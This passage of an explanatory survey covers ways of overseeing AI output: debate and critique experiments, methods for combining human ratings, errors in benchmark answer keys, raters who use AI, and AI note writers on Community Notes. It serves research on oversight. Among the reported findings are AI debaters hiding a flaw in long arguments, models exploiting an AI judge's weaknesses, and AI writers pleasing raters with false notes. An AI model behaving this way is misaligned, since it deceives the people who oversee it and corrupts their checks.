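The result assumes that both models play perfectly and that the judge decides the final point correctly every time. For the hardest of these problems, perfect play would take more computing power than anyone will ever have. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and say that in practice debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test.

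In their own experiment, the judge was a piece of software that had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing models chose the pixels. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes a later version with better comparisons. As the models became more capable, the judge's accuracy fell when a single model advised it but held steady when models debated. However, debate did barely better than pooling the judge's guesses from random parts of the image.

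### A flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors. A number that isn't prime must have a factor between 2 and its square root, so Alice splits that range in two and claims that neither part contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't say which without finding a factor, and that may be far beyond his computing power.

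This is the obfuscated-argument problem, in which a debater spreads a false case over so many steps that no one can locate the flaw, even if both debaters know there is one. The prime-number example is artificial, since Bob could explain his test to the judge. But the problem also came up in 2020, when Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters with the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents could not concisely rebut.

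Spot checks don't help much here. If one step in a 200-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks five steps at random has a 2.5% chance of finding it, and otherwise she can't tell the argument from a correct one. The debaters could write out every step in advance in a form the judge can check, much like a formal proof, but debate was attractive because it avoided that work.

In the prover-estimator debate proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she can't find one that is off, Bob wins. For the 600-digit number, he could give each of her two claims a probability of 50%. Alice doesn't know where the factor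 is either, so she can't show that one of his numbers is wrong. Her argument needs both claims to be true, and she loses.

In prover-estimator debate, an honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover while using comparable computing power. An honest prover can win too, but only with a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. If an argument needs 20 independent steps to be right and each has a 99% chance, the whole argument has an 82% chance. At 95% per step, it has only a 36% chance. The estimator can therefore defeat such an argument by slightly doubting every step, even if every step is correct.

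So the method rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Provers can sometimes avoid this by offering many separate pieces of evidence, such as a large set of software tests, so that no single piece matters much. Long chains of reasoning in which every step is essential remain a problem. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

### Experiments with human judges

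Recent experiments show that debate helps modestly in some settings. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known technologies. Participants chose between two statements, for example whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

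The debate result is weaker than it looks. Judging from the percentages, the group had 92 people, who started out doing worse than guessing, and in a group that size 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Three other groups read debates as part of other tests. Across all four groups, about 59% of some 400 people were right after reading a debate, which is unlikely to be luck but is far from reliable. Confidence was a useful signal, since people who reported at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. AI judges gained less consistently. Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, perhaps by chance.

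In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong opinions. They asked 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to assess factual claims about the disease. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

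The single advisers were very persuasive. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Judging from the study's figures, judges ended up right in 84% of cases when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. Debate gave judges some protection. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

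But these advisers were designed to be wrong about half the time, and most AI systems do better than that. If judges kept responding the same way, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would make them more accurate than debate did. The case for debate is therefore strongest when the judge has little idea how much to trust the system.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Everyone could question it, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone got 75%. The opposing arguments did help on the questions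 the AI had got wrong. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

In a Google DeepMind study, debate didn't improve people's accuracy as judges. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini, and looked closely at 280 that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. People working alone judged 69.3% of these correctly. Those who saw two complete AI analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, did no better. The judges may have learned little from the analyses because the analyses didn't respond to each other and the judges could search the web themselves.

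People's accuracy rose to 73.3% when they saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Seeing the reasoning and verdict helped them more when the AI was right but made them less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. In a later round with more practised checkers, the evidence alone made no significant difference, and showing the full analysis with a verdict and a confidence score lowered accuracy.

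Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something that the judge can't easily find out, and earlier studies fit this pattern. In a 2022 study, short debates about a story didn't help judges who had limited time to read it. Debate did help in a 2023 study in which the judges couldn't see the story at all, the debates were longer, and the judges could ask questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found a substantial benefit for people who couldn't see the text. They also found that a more capable single adviser made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

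### Criticism without a reply

A critique is simpler than a debate because the model being criticized doesn't reply. When the judge is an AI, critique may work almost as well. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found in experiments with code and logic puzzles that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

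Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested critiques on 32 annotators answering hard mathematics questions from Chinese school exams. The annotators got 43.8% right on their own and 68.8% when they could compare two answers from an AI model. They got 70.3% when they also had AI critiques of those answers, and 65.6% with critiques of the critiques. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing the answers, since the critiques added only one correct answer in a set of 64 questions. Critiques helped more on an English test with a smaller model, raising accuracy from 59.4% to 67.2%.

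OpenAI built a critic model in 2024 to help people find errors in AI output. As Jain and colleagues summarise the results, the critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a large practical test of AI critique in scientific peer review. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 comments that human and AI reviewers had made on 82 papers from Nature-family journals. They judged whether each comment was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining these three criteria, the AI reviewers did better than the top-rated human reviewer. They also found valid problems that the human reviewers had missed.

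AI critics seem worse at deciding what matters. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on AI reviews at a major AI conference. In 5,834 survey responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several counts, including technical accuracy, but the AI struggled to judge which problems were significant. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), the latest models take most of their criticisms from the appendix. An editor could confirm every point in such a review and still learn little about whether the paper's main claim is right.

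### Trusting the helper

A judge who can't assess an answer may be no better at assessing a critique of it. She could end up trusting the critic instead, like Hardwig's layman, who can check an expert only by asking another expert. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of involving them. A critic can also mislead without saying anything false. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) found signs in a small trial that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors look at.

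Supporters of debate reply that rival helpers will expose each other's false claims. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) argues that as models get better at making convincing false arguments, judges will need adversaries to point out the lies. The judge doesn't have to trust either side if their dispute narrows to something she can check. The COVID-19 experiment supports this, because judges gave up right answers less often when they heard both sides.

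The reply assumes that one rival will argue for the truth. In the debate experiments, researchers ensured this by assigning the correct answer to one side. Outside an experiment, two copies of the same model may share a false belief, and then neither will challenge it. Using different models may not be enough, because the AI reviewers of the Nature-family papers overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers did.

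Training on judges' verdicts is also risky because it rewards whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debaters learned to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained through debate were less likely to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring than models trained in the usual way on an AI judge's feedback.

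*When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking two things before anyone relies on debate for a new kind of task: whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies critiques or simply trusts them. Researchers could test the second by mixing false criticisms with true ones and counting how many of the false ones the judge accepts.

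## Combining many human judgments into a ground truth

Debate and critique are meant to make one judge more accurate. Organisations that need reliable labels usually take the simpler approach of asking several people about the same item, but those people often disagree. Suppose three of five raters mark an AI-written sentence about a drug as accurate and two mark it as inaccurate. Before engineers can use that sentence to score other AI systems, someone has to turn the five verdicts into one label.

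### Majority vote

The commonest rule is to go with the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet explained in 1785 why this can work. If each of three raters is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three raters are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, or 94.2% with five such raters. If p is above one half, adding raters makes the majority more reliable, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If p is below one half, the effect reverses. When three raters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

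The independence assumption fails if all five raters look up the drug on the same website. If the website is wrong, five raters are no better than one. Keeping them from talking to each other doesn't solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never influence one another can still make the same errors because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods.

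Partly shared errors also do a lot of damage. In an invented example, seven items in eight are straightforward, and each rater gets 90% of them right. The eighth repeats a popular myth, and each rater gets only 10% of such items right. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority improves much less:

| Number of raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one item in eight misleading |
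|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 86.9% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 87.5% |

The second group can't get past 87.5% by adding more raters of the same kind, because a bigger crowd is even more likely to be wrong about the myths. To do better, it needs raters with better or different evidence.

Majority vote also gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. If a rater who is right 90% of the time joins two who are right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the first rater alone.

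### The Dawid-Skene method

An organiser who knew how accurate each rater was could give the better ones more weight. If a task has two possible answers and raters are equally likely to err in either direction, the right weight for a rater who is correct with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets ln 9, or 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5, or 0.41, and five of them together get 2.03, slightly less than the one good rater. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, she has a 54% chance of being right when all five disagree with her.

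Organisers usually don't know these accuracies and have no answer key to measure them with. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who wanted to recover patients' true responses from medical records, found a way to estimate the accuracies from the raters' answers alone. Crowdsourcing has relied heavily on their model ever since, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

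Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each answer yes or no on 100 items. All three agree on 39 items. Ana is the odd one out on 15, Ben on 19 and Carla on 27. The method then has four steps:

1. Guess the labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate by comparing her answers with those guesses. Ana matches them on 85 items, Ben on 81 and Carla on 73.
3. Reweight the answers using these rates, which gives each item a probability of being a yes. At this point Ana has a 33% chance of being right when the other two disagree with her.
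4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item as partly yes and partly no, until the numbers stop changing.

The accuracy estimates settle at 90% for Ana, 70% for Ben and 60% for Carla. Ana now has a 72% chance of being right when she disagrees with both Ben and Carla, so the final labels match her answers on all 15 of those items. If the estimates are correct, about 90% of the labels are right, compared with 83% for majority vote.

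The extra information comes from the pattern of agreement. Ana agrees with Ben on 66 items and with Carla on 58, but Ben and Carla agree on only 54, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. The best explanation is that Ana is usually right. The counts in this example are exactly what raters of those accuracies would produce on average. A real batch of 100 items would give much rougher estimates.

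The full method also allows for raters who err more in one direction than the other. It gives each rater a "confusion matrix", a table of how often she gives each answer for each true answer. If a nervous checker flags 95% of wrong outputs but also 40% of correct ones, for example, her flags get a weight of only 0.86, while her approvals get 2.48 because she rarely approves a wrong output.

Like Condorcet's theorem, the method depends on independence. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the assumption as independent errors given the true label. When most of the raters share a mistake, repeating the estimation makes the results worse. Suppose three of the five raters believe the same myth about a drug. The first guess at the labels repeats the myth, so the three believers look accurate and gain weight while the other two lose it, even on questions unrelated to the myth.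 The organiser can't tell from the answers alone whether people agree because they are right or because something has misled them all, and so needs outside information, such as some items with known answers.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI classifiers instead of human raters, and used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. The human labels were needed because a disagreement between only two raters doesn't show which one is better. The study also assumed that the two classifiers' errors were independent, which is doubtful for language models trained on much the same text.

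### Paying people for honest answers

All this assumes that raters report what they think. A rater who earns a few cents per item may click without reading. Paying her when she agrees with another rater is an obvious remedy, but it can discourage honesty.

Suppose one AI output in ten is wrong, and raters report a fault in 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. A rater who sees a fault can work out that the next rater has only a 43% chance of reporting one. If she is paid only when their reports match, she can expect to earn more by not reporting the fault.

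Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better scheme in 2005, called peer prediction. It pays a rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's. In the example, the organiser treats the report "faulty" as a forecast that the next rater has a 43% chance of saying the same, and treats "fine" as a forecast of 12%. The payment is one dollar minus the square of the forecast's error. A rater who has seen a fault can expect 75.5 cents if she reports it and 65.7 cents if she doesn't. Raters earn the most on average by reporting honestly, provided the others are honest too.

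That condition is a serious weakness, because if everyone says "fine" without reading anything, each earns 98.6 cents per item, while honest raters average 87.3. Later schemes subtract the agreement that two raters reach on unrelated items, so people earn nothing by always giving the same answer. The 2005 scheme also requires the organiser to know the probabilities in advance.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require this. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score for an answer is

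ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 35% of people call a claim false but the average prediction was 20%, "false" scores 0.56. "True", with 65% against a predicted 80%, scores −0.21. A second part of the score rewards good predictions. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so a person's honest answer is her best bet for one that turns out to be surprisingly common.

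Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to choose the correct answer. People who know that a claim is a myth often also know that many others believe it, while the believers expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The correct answer then gets more votes than people predicted, so the method can pick it even when only a well-informed minority chose it. But the method can also favor a conspiracy theory, whose followers likewise know that most people reject it. Prelec's proof that raters earn more by answering honestly assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs. Raters also have to trust a payment formula that few of them will understand.

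AI makes these schemes harder to run, because two workers who paste in the same chatbot's answers will agree even though neither has looked at the item. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) draws on peer prediction to deal with workers who may have used a language model. An organiser could run the chatbot too, and pay only for agreement beyond what its answers would produce.

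### When disagreement is information

The methods so far treat disagreement between raters as error that the organiser should remove. In 2015 the computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that this is often a mistake, since disagreement can come from an unclear item or overlapping categories as well as from a careless rater. They called the idea that each item has one correct label a myth, and proposed collecting many labels per item and keeping them all.

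If 15 raters judge whether the sentence "Patients who took the drug for migraine reported nausea" says that the drug causes nausea, they may well split eight to seven. Another 15 would probably split in much the same way, because the sentence is ambiguous. If the dataset records only the majority answer, "yes", a model that learns from it will treat this sentence like one that says outright that the drug causes nausea. Recording the eight-to-seven split preserves the difference between the two sentences.

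For some questions there may be no true label to find. Jury theorems need a correct answer that exists independently of the vote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of taste may not have one. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgments do. If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, a model could learn to predict that split, though it may also matter who the 60% are. In political decisions, the encyclopedia adds, the question is often ambiguous. People voting for a president may be judging who would best serve the public or who would best satisfy their own preferences. In such cases, rewriting the question will help more than adding voters.

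Still, many disagreements among raters are just noise. Researchers can check by asking the same raters again a few weeks later. If most repeat their answers, the difference of opinion is probably real, but if many switch, they were probably guessing. Some questions, such as a drug's maximum safe dose, have a correct answer even when raters disagree.

Even where there is no true label, someone may have to act on the ratings. For example, a platform has to either keep a joke up or remove it, even when raters are split. An arbiter then has to choose a rule for combining the ratings, such as a simple majority, a veto for the people the joke is about, or bridging, which Community Notes uses. Estimates of the raters' accuracy can't determine which rule to choose, because the choice is about whose judgment should count.

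### Errors in expert-written tests

Experts disagree too, even about questions that are supposed to have one clear answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing AI models. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. With few exceptions, the organisers accepted a question only if leading AI models got it wrong.

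That filter makes the test hard, but it also lets through questions whose official answers are wrong. For example, if 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers and the models can answer 80% of the rest, the filter rejects 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers with graduate degrees then looked at the questions that passed, but the organisers did not expect them to check every solution in full.

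Estimates of the resulting error rate vary. In the organisers' own audits, students from top American universities worked through samples of 200 questions. The final estimate was that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the answers. FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, used a mixture of human review and AI analysis and found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found an error rate of about 18%.

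Part of the gap comes from how the auditors combined their verdicts. In the organisers' review, the rate rises from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as wrong. The organisers defend the lower figure by arguing that one reviewer sometimes knew of important evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. This is a good reason to let experts discuss a question before they vote, though discussion also makes their verdicts less independent.

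Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions with teams of experts and AI models. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A revision might only add a missing assumption or correct the notation, so these figures don't mean that nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The uncertain questions include some that experts couldn't agree on and some that needed expertise the teams didn't have. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the approved and revised questions combined than on the original test.

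The problem seems to be worse in physics. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 98 of 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam on every attempt. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine those 98 questions. The physicists blamed the question or its official answer in 86 cases, the grading software in 4, and the model in 8. Removing the 86 flawed questions raised the model's score from 47% to 79%.

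Nearly all of that rise comes from dropping questions the model had failed. It went from about 96 correct answers out of 202 to about 91 out of 116. Dropping those questions is fair if they were really flawed, but the physicists didn't examine the questions the model had got right, some of which may also have wrong official answers. They avoided this problem in another audit, of CMT-Benchmark, a test about the physics of solids and liquids, by reviewing all 50 questions. They found faults in 30 and repaired 29 of those, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

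Some of the faults were simple. One question, from a different test, asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. In another case, grading software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it.

Error rates are lower in most older and easier tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites estimates of 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and an average of at least 3.3% for ten older datasets. Its own audit removed 5.3% of 69,168 Arabic questions, but the share removed ranged from 0.6% of one test to 18.2% of a medical test.

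Such errors matter more as models improve. If 15% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%, and a model that scores 95% must be reproducing some of the mistakes, perhaps because it saw the test in training. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that labels stay unchanged after a benchmark is released, and that developers copy them, errors included, into later benchmarks and training data.

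Land and Bikel look for bad labels statistically, using the pattern of which models get which questions right. For example, an official answer is suspect if strong models miss the question and weak ones get it right. Of the questions their method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a related method to choose questions for experts to review, and the experts found 16 invalid questions that had remained after an earlier clean-up.

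This saves experts a lot of time, but which questions they review depends on the AI models' answers. If the models have learned the same mistake that is in the answer key, their answers will match the key and nobody will review the question.

### When raters use AI

Human labels are useful for testing AI because they are produced independently of it, but that independence can no longer be safely assumed. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked online workers to summarise research abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

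Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others had missed it. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on the research recruitment platform Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to answer parts of the survey.

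These figures are for written answers, and workers may use AI less when they only have to click a label. But any who did use it would be harder to catch, because the researchers mostly noticed AI use from unusually fast work or from writing style, which a click doesn't have.

Raters can also copy AI without meaning to. To save time, many labelling projects show raters an AI's suggested label and ask them to correct it. Automation bias then makes the AI look better than it is. Suppose raters check 1,000 yes-or-no labels from an AI that is right 85% of the time. They catch 40% of the errors and reject 2% of the correct labels, as people given AI explanations did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The raters correct 60 of the AI's 150 errors but wrongly change 17 of its 850 correct labels, so 107 of the final labels are wrong.

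If engineers then test the same AI against those labels, it will score 92%. A better AI that is right 88% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, will score only 80% and so rank below it. Adding raters would not help much, because the same suggestion would influence all of them.

The simplest protection is to have some raters label a random sample of the items without seeing any suggestion, and to compare their labels with the other raters' labels. Methods that use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels need the same protection, as do juries that choose between two models' answers.

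### Keeping verdicts for reuse

Much of the judgment people put into checking AI is also lost because nobody records it. An engineer may spend an hour confirming that a chatbot's advice is sound, and a colleague may spend another hour checking the same advice a week later. In *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose storing such verdicts as "Knowledge Objects". Each contains a claim, its evidence, the conditions under which it holds, and who validated it, when, and with how much confidence.

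One example is a record of the claim that sharing a single database connection across a piece of software causes faults when a service handles more than 100 requests per second. The evidence is load tests and reports on 12 past failures. A senior engineer has validated the claim for web services, but the record marks it as unvalidated for batch processing. Six weeks later, a colleague finds an exception to the claim and adds it to the record for future users.

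AI would draft these records from people's ordinary work with it, and experts would approve or correct them. Other people and AI systems could then look them up. Liu and colleagues argue that validation need not slow everyone down, because one engineer can check a claim and 99 others can reuse the verdict. If a check takes half an hour, that saves nearly 50 hours. They would also reserve the strictest checks for high-stakes claims and label the rest as unvalidated. They note that only about 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles have the top "Featured" rating, which requires a rigorous review.

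The saving has a drawback they don't discuss. If 100 engineers check a claim separately, some will probably notice a mistake, but if 99 rely on the first one's verdict, they all share any error she makes, much like the raters who used the same website. She may also have approved the claim partly because the AI's draft was persuasive. Being able to correct a record helps only if later users keep looking for faults in claims that already carry an expert's name.

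An organisation could reduce this risk by asking several people to validate important claims independently, and storing each person's verdict instead of a single "validated" mark. Later users could then see any disagreement and give less weight to validators whose other verdicts had proved wrong. Liu and colleagues present no trial of their proposal, but they suggest pilots within one or two years to test whether AI systems make fewer errors with validated records than with unvalidated ones.

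## Community Notes: AI writes, people rate

Community Notes publishes a note only if volunteer raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a method called bridging. It uses bridging because a majority vote on the subjects it covers would often show only which side had more raters. The scheme began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch on Twitter (now X). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar schemes.

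A rater marks a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add tags such as "incorrect" or "note not needed". The software then gives the note one of three statuses. "Helpful" notes are public, "not helpful" notes stay hidden, and all others wait for more ratings. After two weeks the status becomes permanent.

### The scoring formula

The software counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

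r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is a constant that reflects how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, and iₙ is the note's quality. The last term is the match between the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's viewpoint, fₙ. It raises the prediction when fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

Every hour, the software searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, which come from about 1.5 million raters and cover about 3 million notes. It receives no information about anyone's politics, but in practice the viewpoint number closely follows the divide between left and right.

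A note's score is iₙ, the part of its popularity that neither lenient raters nor a shared viewpoint can explain. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note currently becomes public only if it has an iₙ of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and passes further checks on its ratings. Since late 2025, X has also run a second model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

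Suppose that μ is 0.2, that all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and that every rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Two notes have 50 ratings each:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 side | 38 of 40 | 18 of 25 |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 side | 1 of 10 | 17 of 25 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 78% | 70% |
| Viewpoint, fₙ | 0.425 | 0.02 |
| Quality, iₙ | 0.325 | 0.5 |

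The last two rows come from solving two equations for each note. For note A, the +1 side's average rating gives 0.95 = 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ, and the −1 side's gives 0.10 = 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ. Adding them gives an iₙ of 0.325, which is too low to pass, while the less popular note B passes. Note A has the higher approval rate only because four-fifths of its raters were on the +1 side. With equal numbers from each side, about 53% would have approved of it.

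### Why most notes never get a verdict

The real software doesn't simply take the best fit. It also penalises large values, and it penalises quality five times as heavily as viewpoint. Laprevotte calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine extra ratings that show no quality at all. If a note has k real ratings and they point to an average quality of r̄, its score is

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

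With 50 ratings, note B's score drops from 0.5 to 0.42, which is still high enough for X to publish it. With fewer than 36 equally good ratings, it would have failed. The penalty keeps X from publishing a note just because a few people happened to like it or coordinated their ratings.

It also means that mild praise can lower a note's score. Near the threshold, a new rating lowers the score unless it is at least 0.40 above the rating the software predicts for that rater. In the example, an average rater who marks a note "somewhat helpful" is only 0.3 above the predicted 0.2, so her rating lowers the score.

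Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had passed every check except the one on quality. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them, and many of these notes will never get more. After their first day, 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from volunteers who had earned the right to write notes.

DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that 88% of all notes are waiting for ratings, a share that has changed little in three years. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the think tank R Street, Purnell (2026) points out that these include notes that already have dozens of ratings but whose support comes almost entirely from one side.

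### The 2025 proposal

Li and colleagues, several of whom run Community Notes at X, proposed in 2025 that AI systems and people both write notes for a single pool, and that only people rate them. The ratings would train the AI writers, a process the researchers call reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model would learn to predict how various kinds of users would rate a note. The software would combine those predictions into an expected iₙ, and the AI writer would learn to produce notes that score high on it.

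Their paper names three risks besides helpfulness hacking, in which AI learns to please raters with false notes. People may lose interest in writing notes once AI writes most of them, which could eventually reduce the number of raters too. AI notes may converge on a bland, inoffensive style, since the formula rewards notes that neither side objects to. There may also be more notes than volunteers have time to rate.

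As countermeasures, Li and colleagues suggest rewarding AI writers for trying new approaches as well as for high predicted scores, and having two AI systems debate a note in front of the rater. They also suggest that X could reuse a note that raters have approved when the same claim appears in another post. This would save raters a lot of work, but a note that fits one post may be wrong or unnecessary on another, so Li and colleagues want users to be able to vote against matching a note to a new post.

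### X's rules for AI writers

Miller and colleagues describe X's rules for AI writers, which limit how much of the volunteers' time each writer can use. A new writer must first pass automatic checks on its latest 50 notes. For example, at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse. After that, its daily limit depends on its "hit rate", the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total number of its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 submitted notes for rating.

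The largest AI writer is X's own program, the Community Writer. One of its two writing models has had extra training on Community Notes data, much as the 2025 proposal recommended. Once a note has three ratings, the program's "deletion model" checks it every minute and withdraws it if it seems unlikely to pass.

These measures save time. The program accounted for 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, but 41% of the proposed notes and only 22% of all ratings. When someone rated one of its notes, the note had a 29% chance of becoming public, compared with 17% for notes by X's top writers.

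These models also have drawbacks. In the widest feed, the model that selects posts discards about a quarter of those for which a person managed to write a helpful note. The deletion model can remove a note after three or four ratings, before the volunteers have reached a verdict, because it forecasts what that verdict will be.

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown per day grew by 86% between September 2025, just before the first AI writer started, and September 2026. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI could have contributed. But in June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no note from a person, not even a rejected one. Without AI writers, many of those posts would presumably have had no note.

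### Do AI notes do better or worse?

Two studies of AI notes seem to contradict each other. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. Li and Bakker compared the AI's 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Purnell compared all the AI and human notes on X from September 2025 to March 2026.

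| | Posts | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
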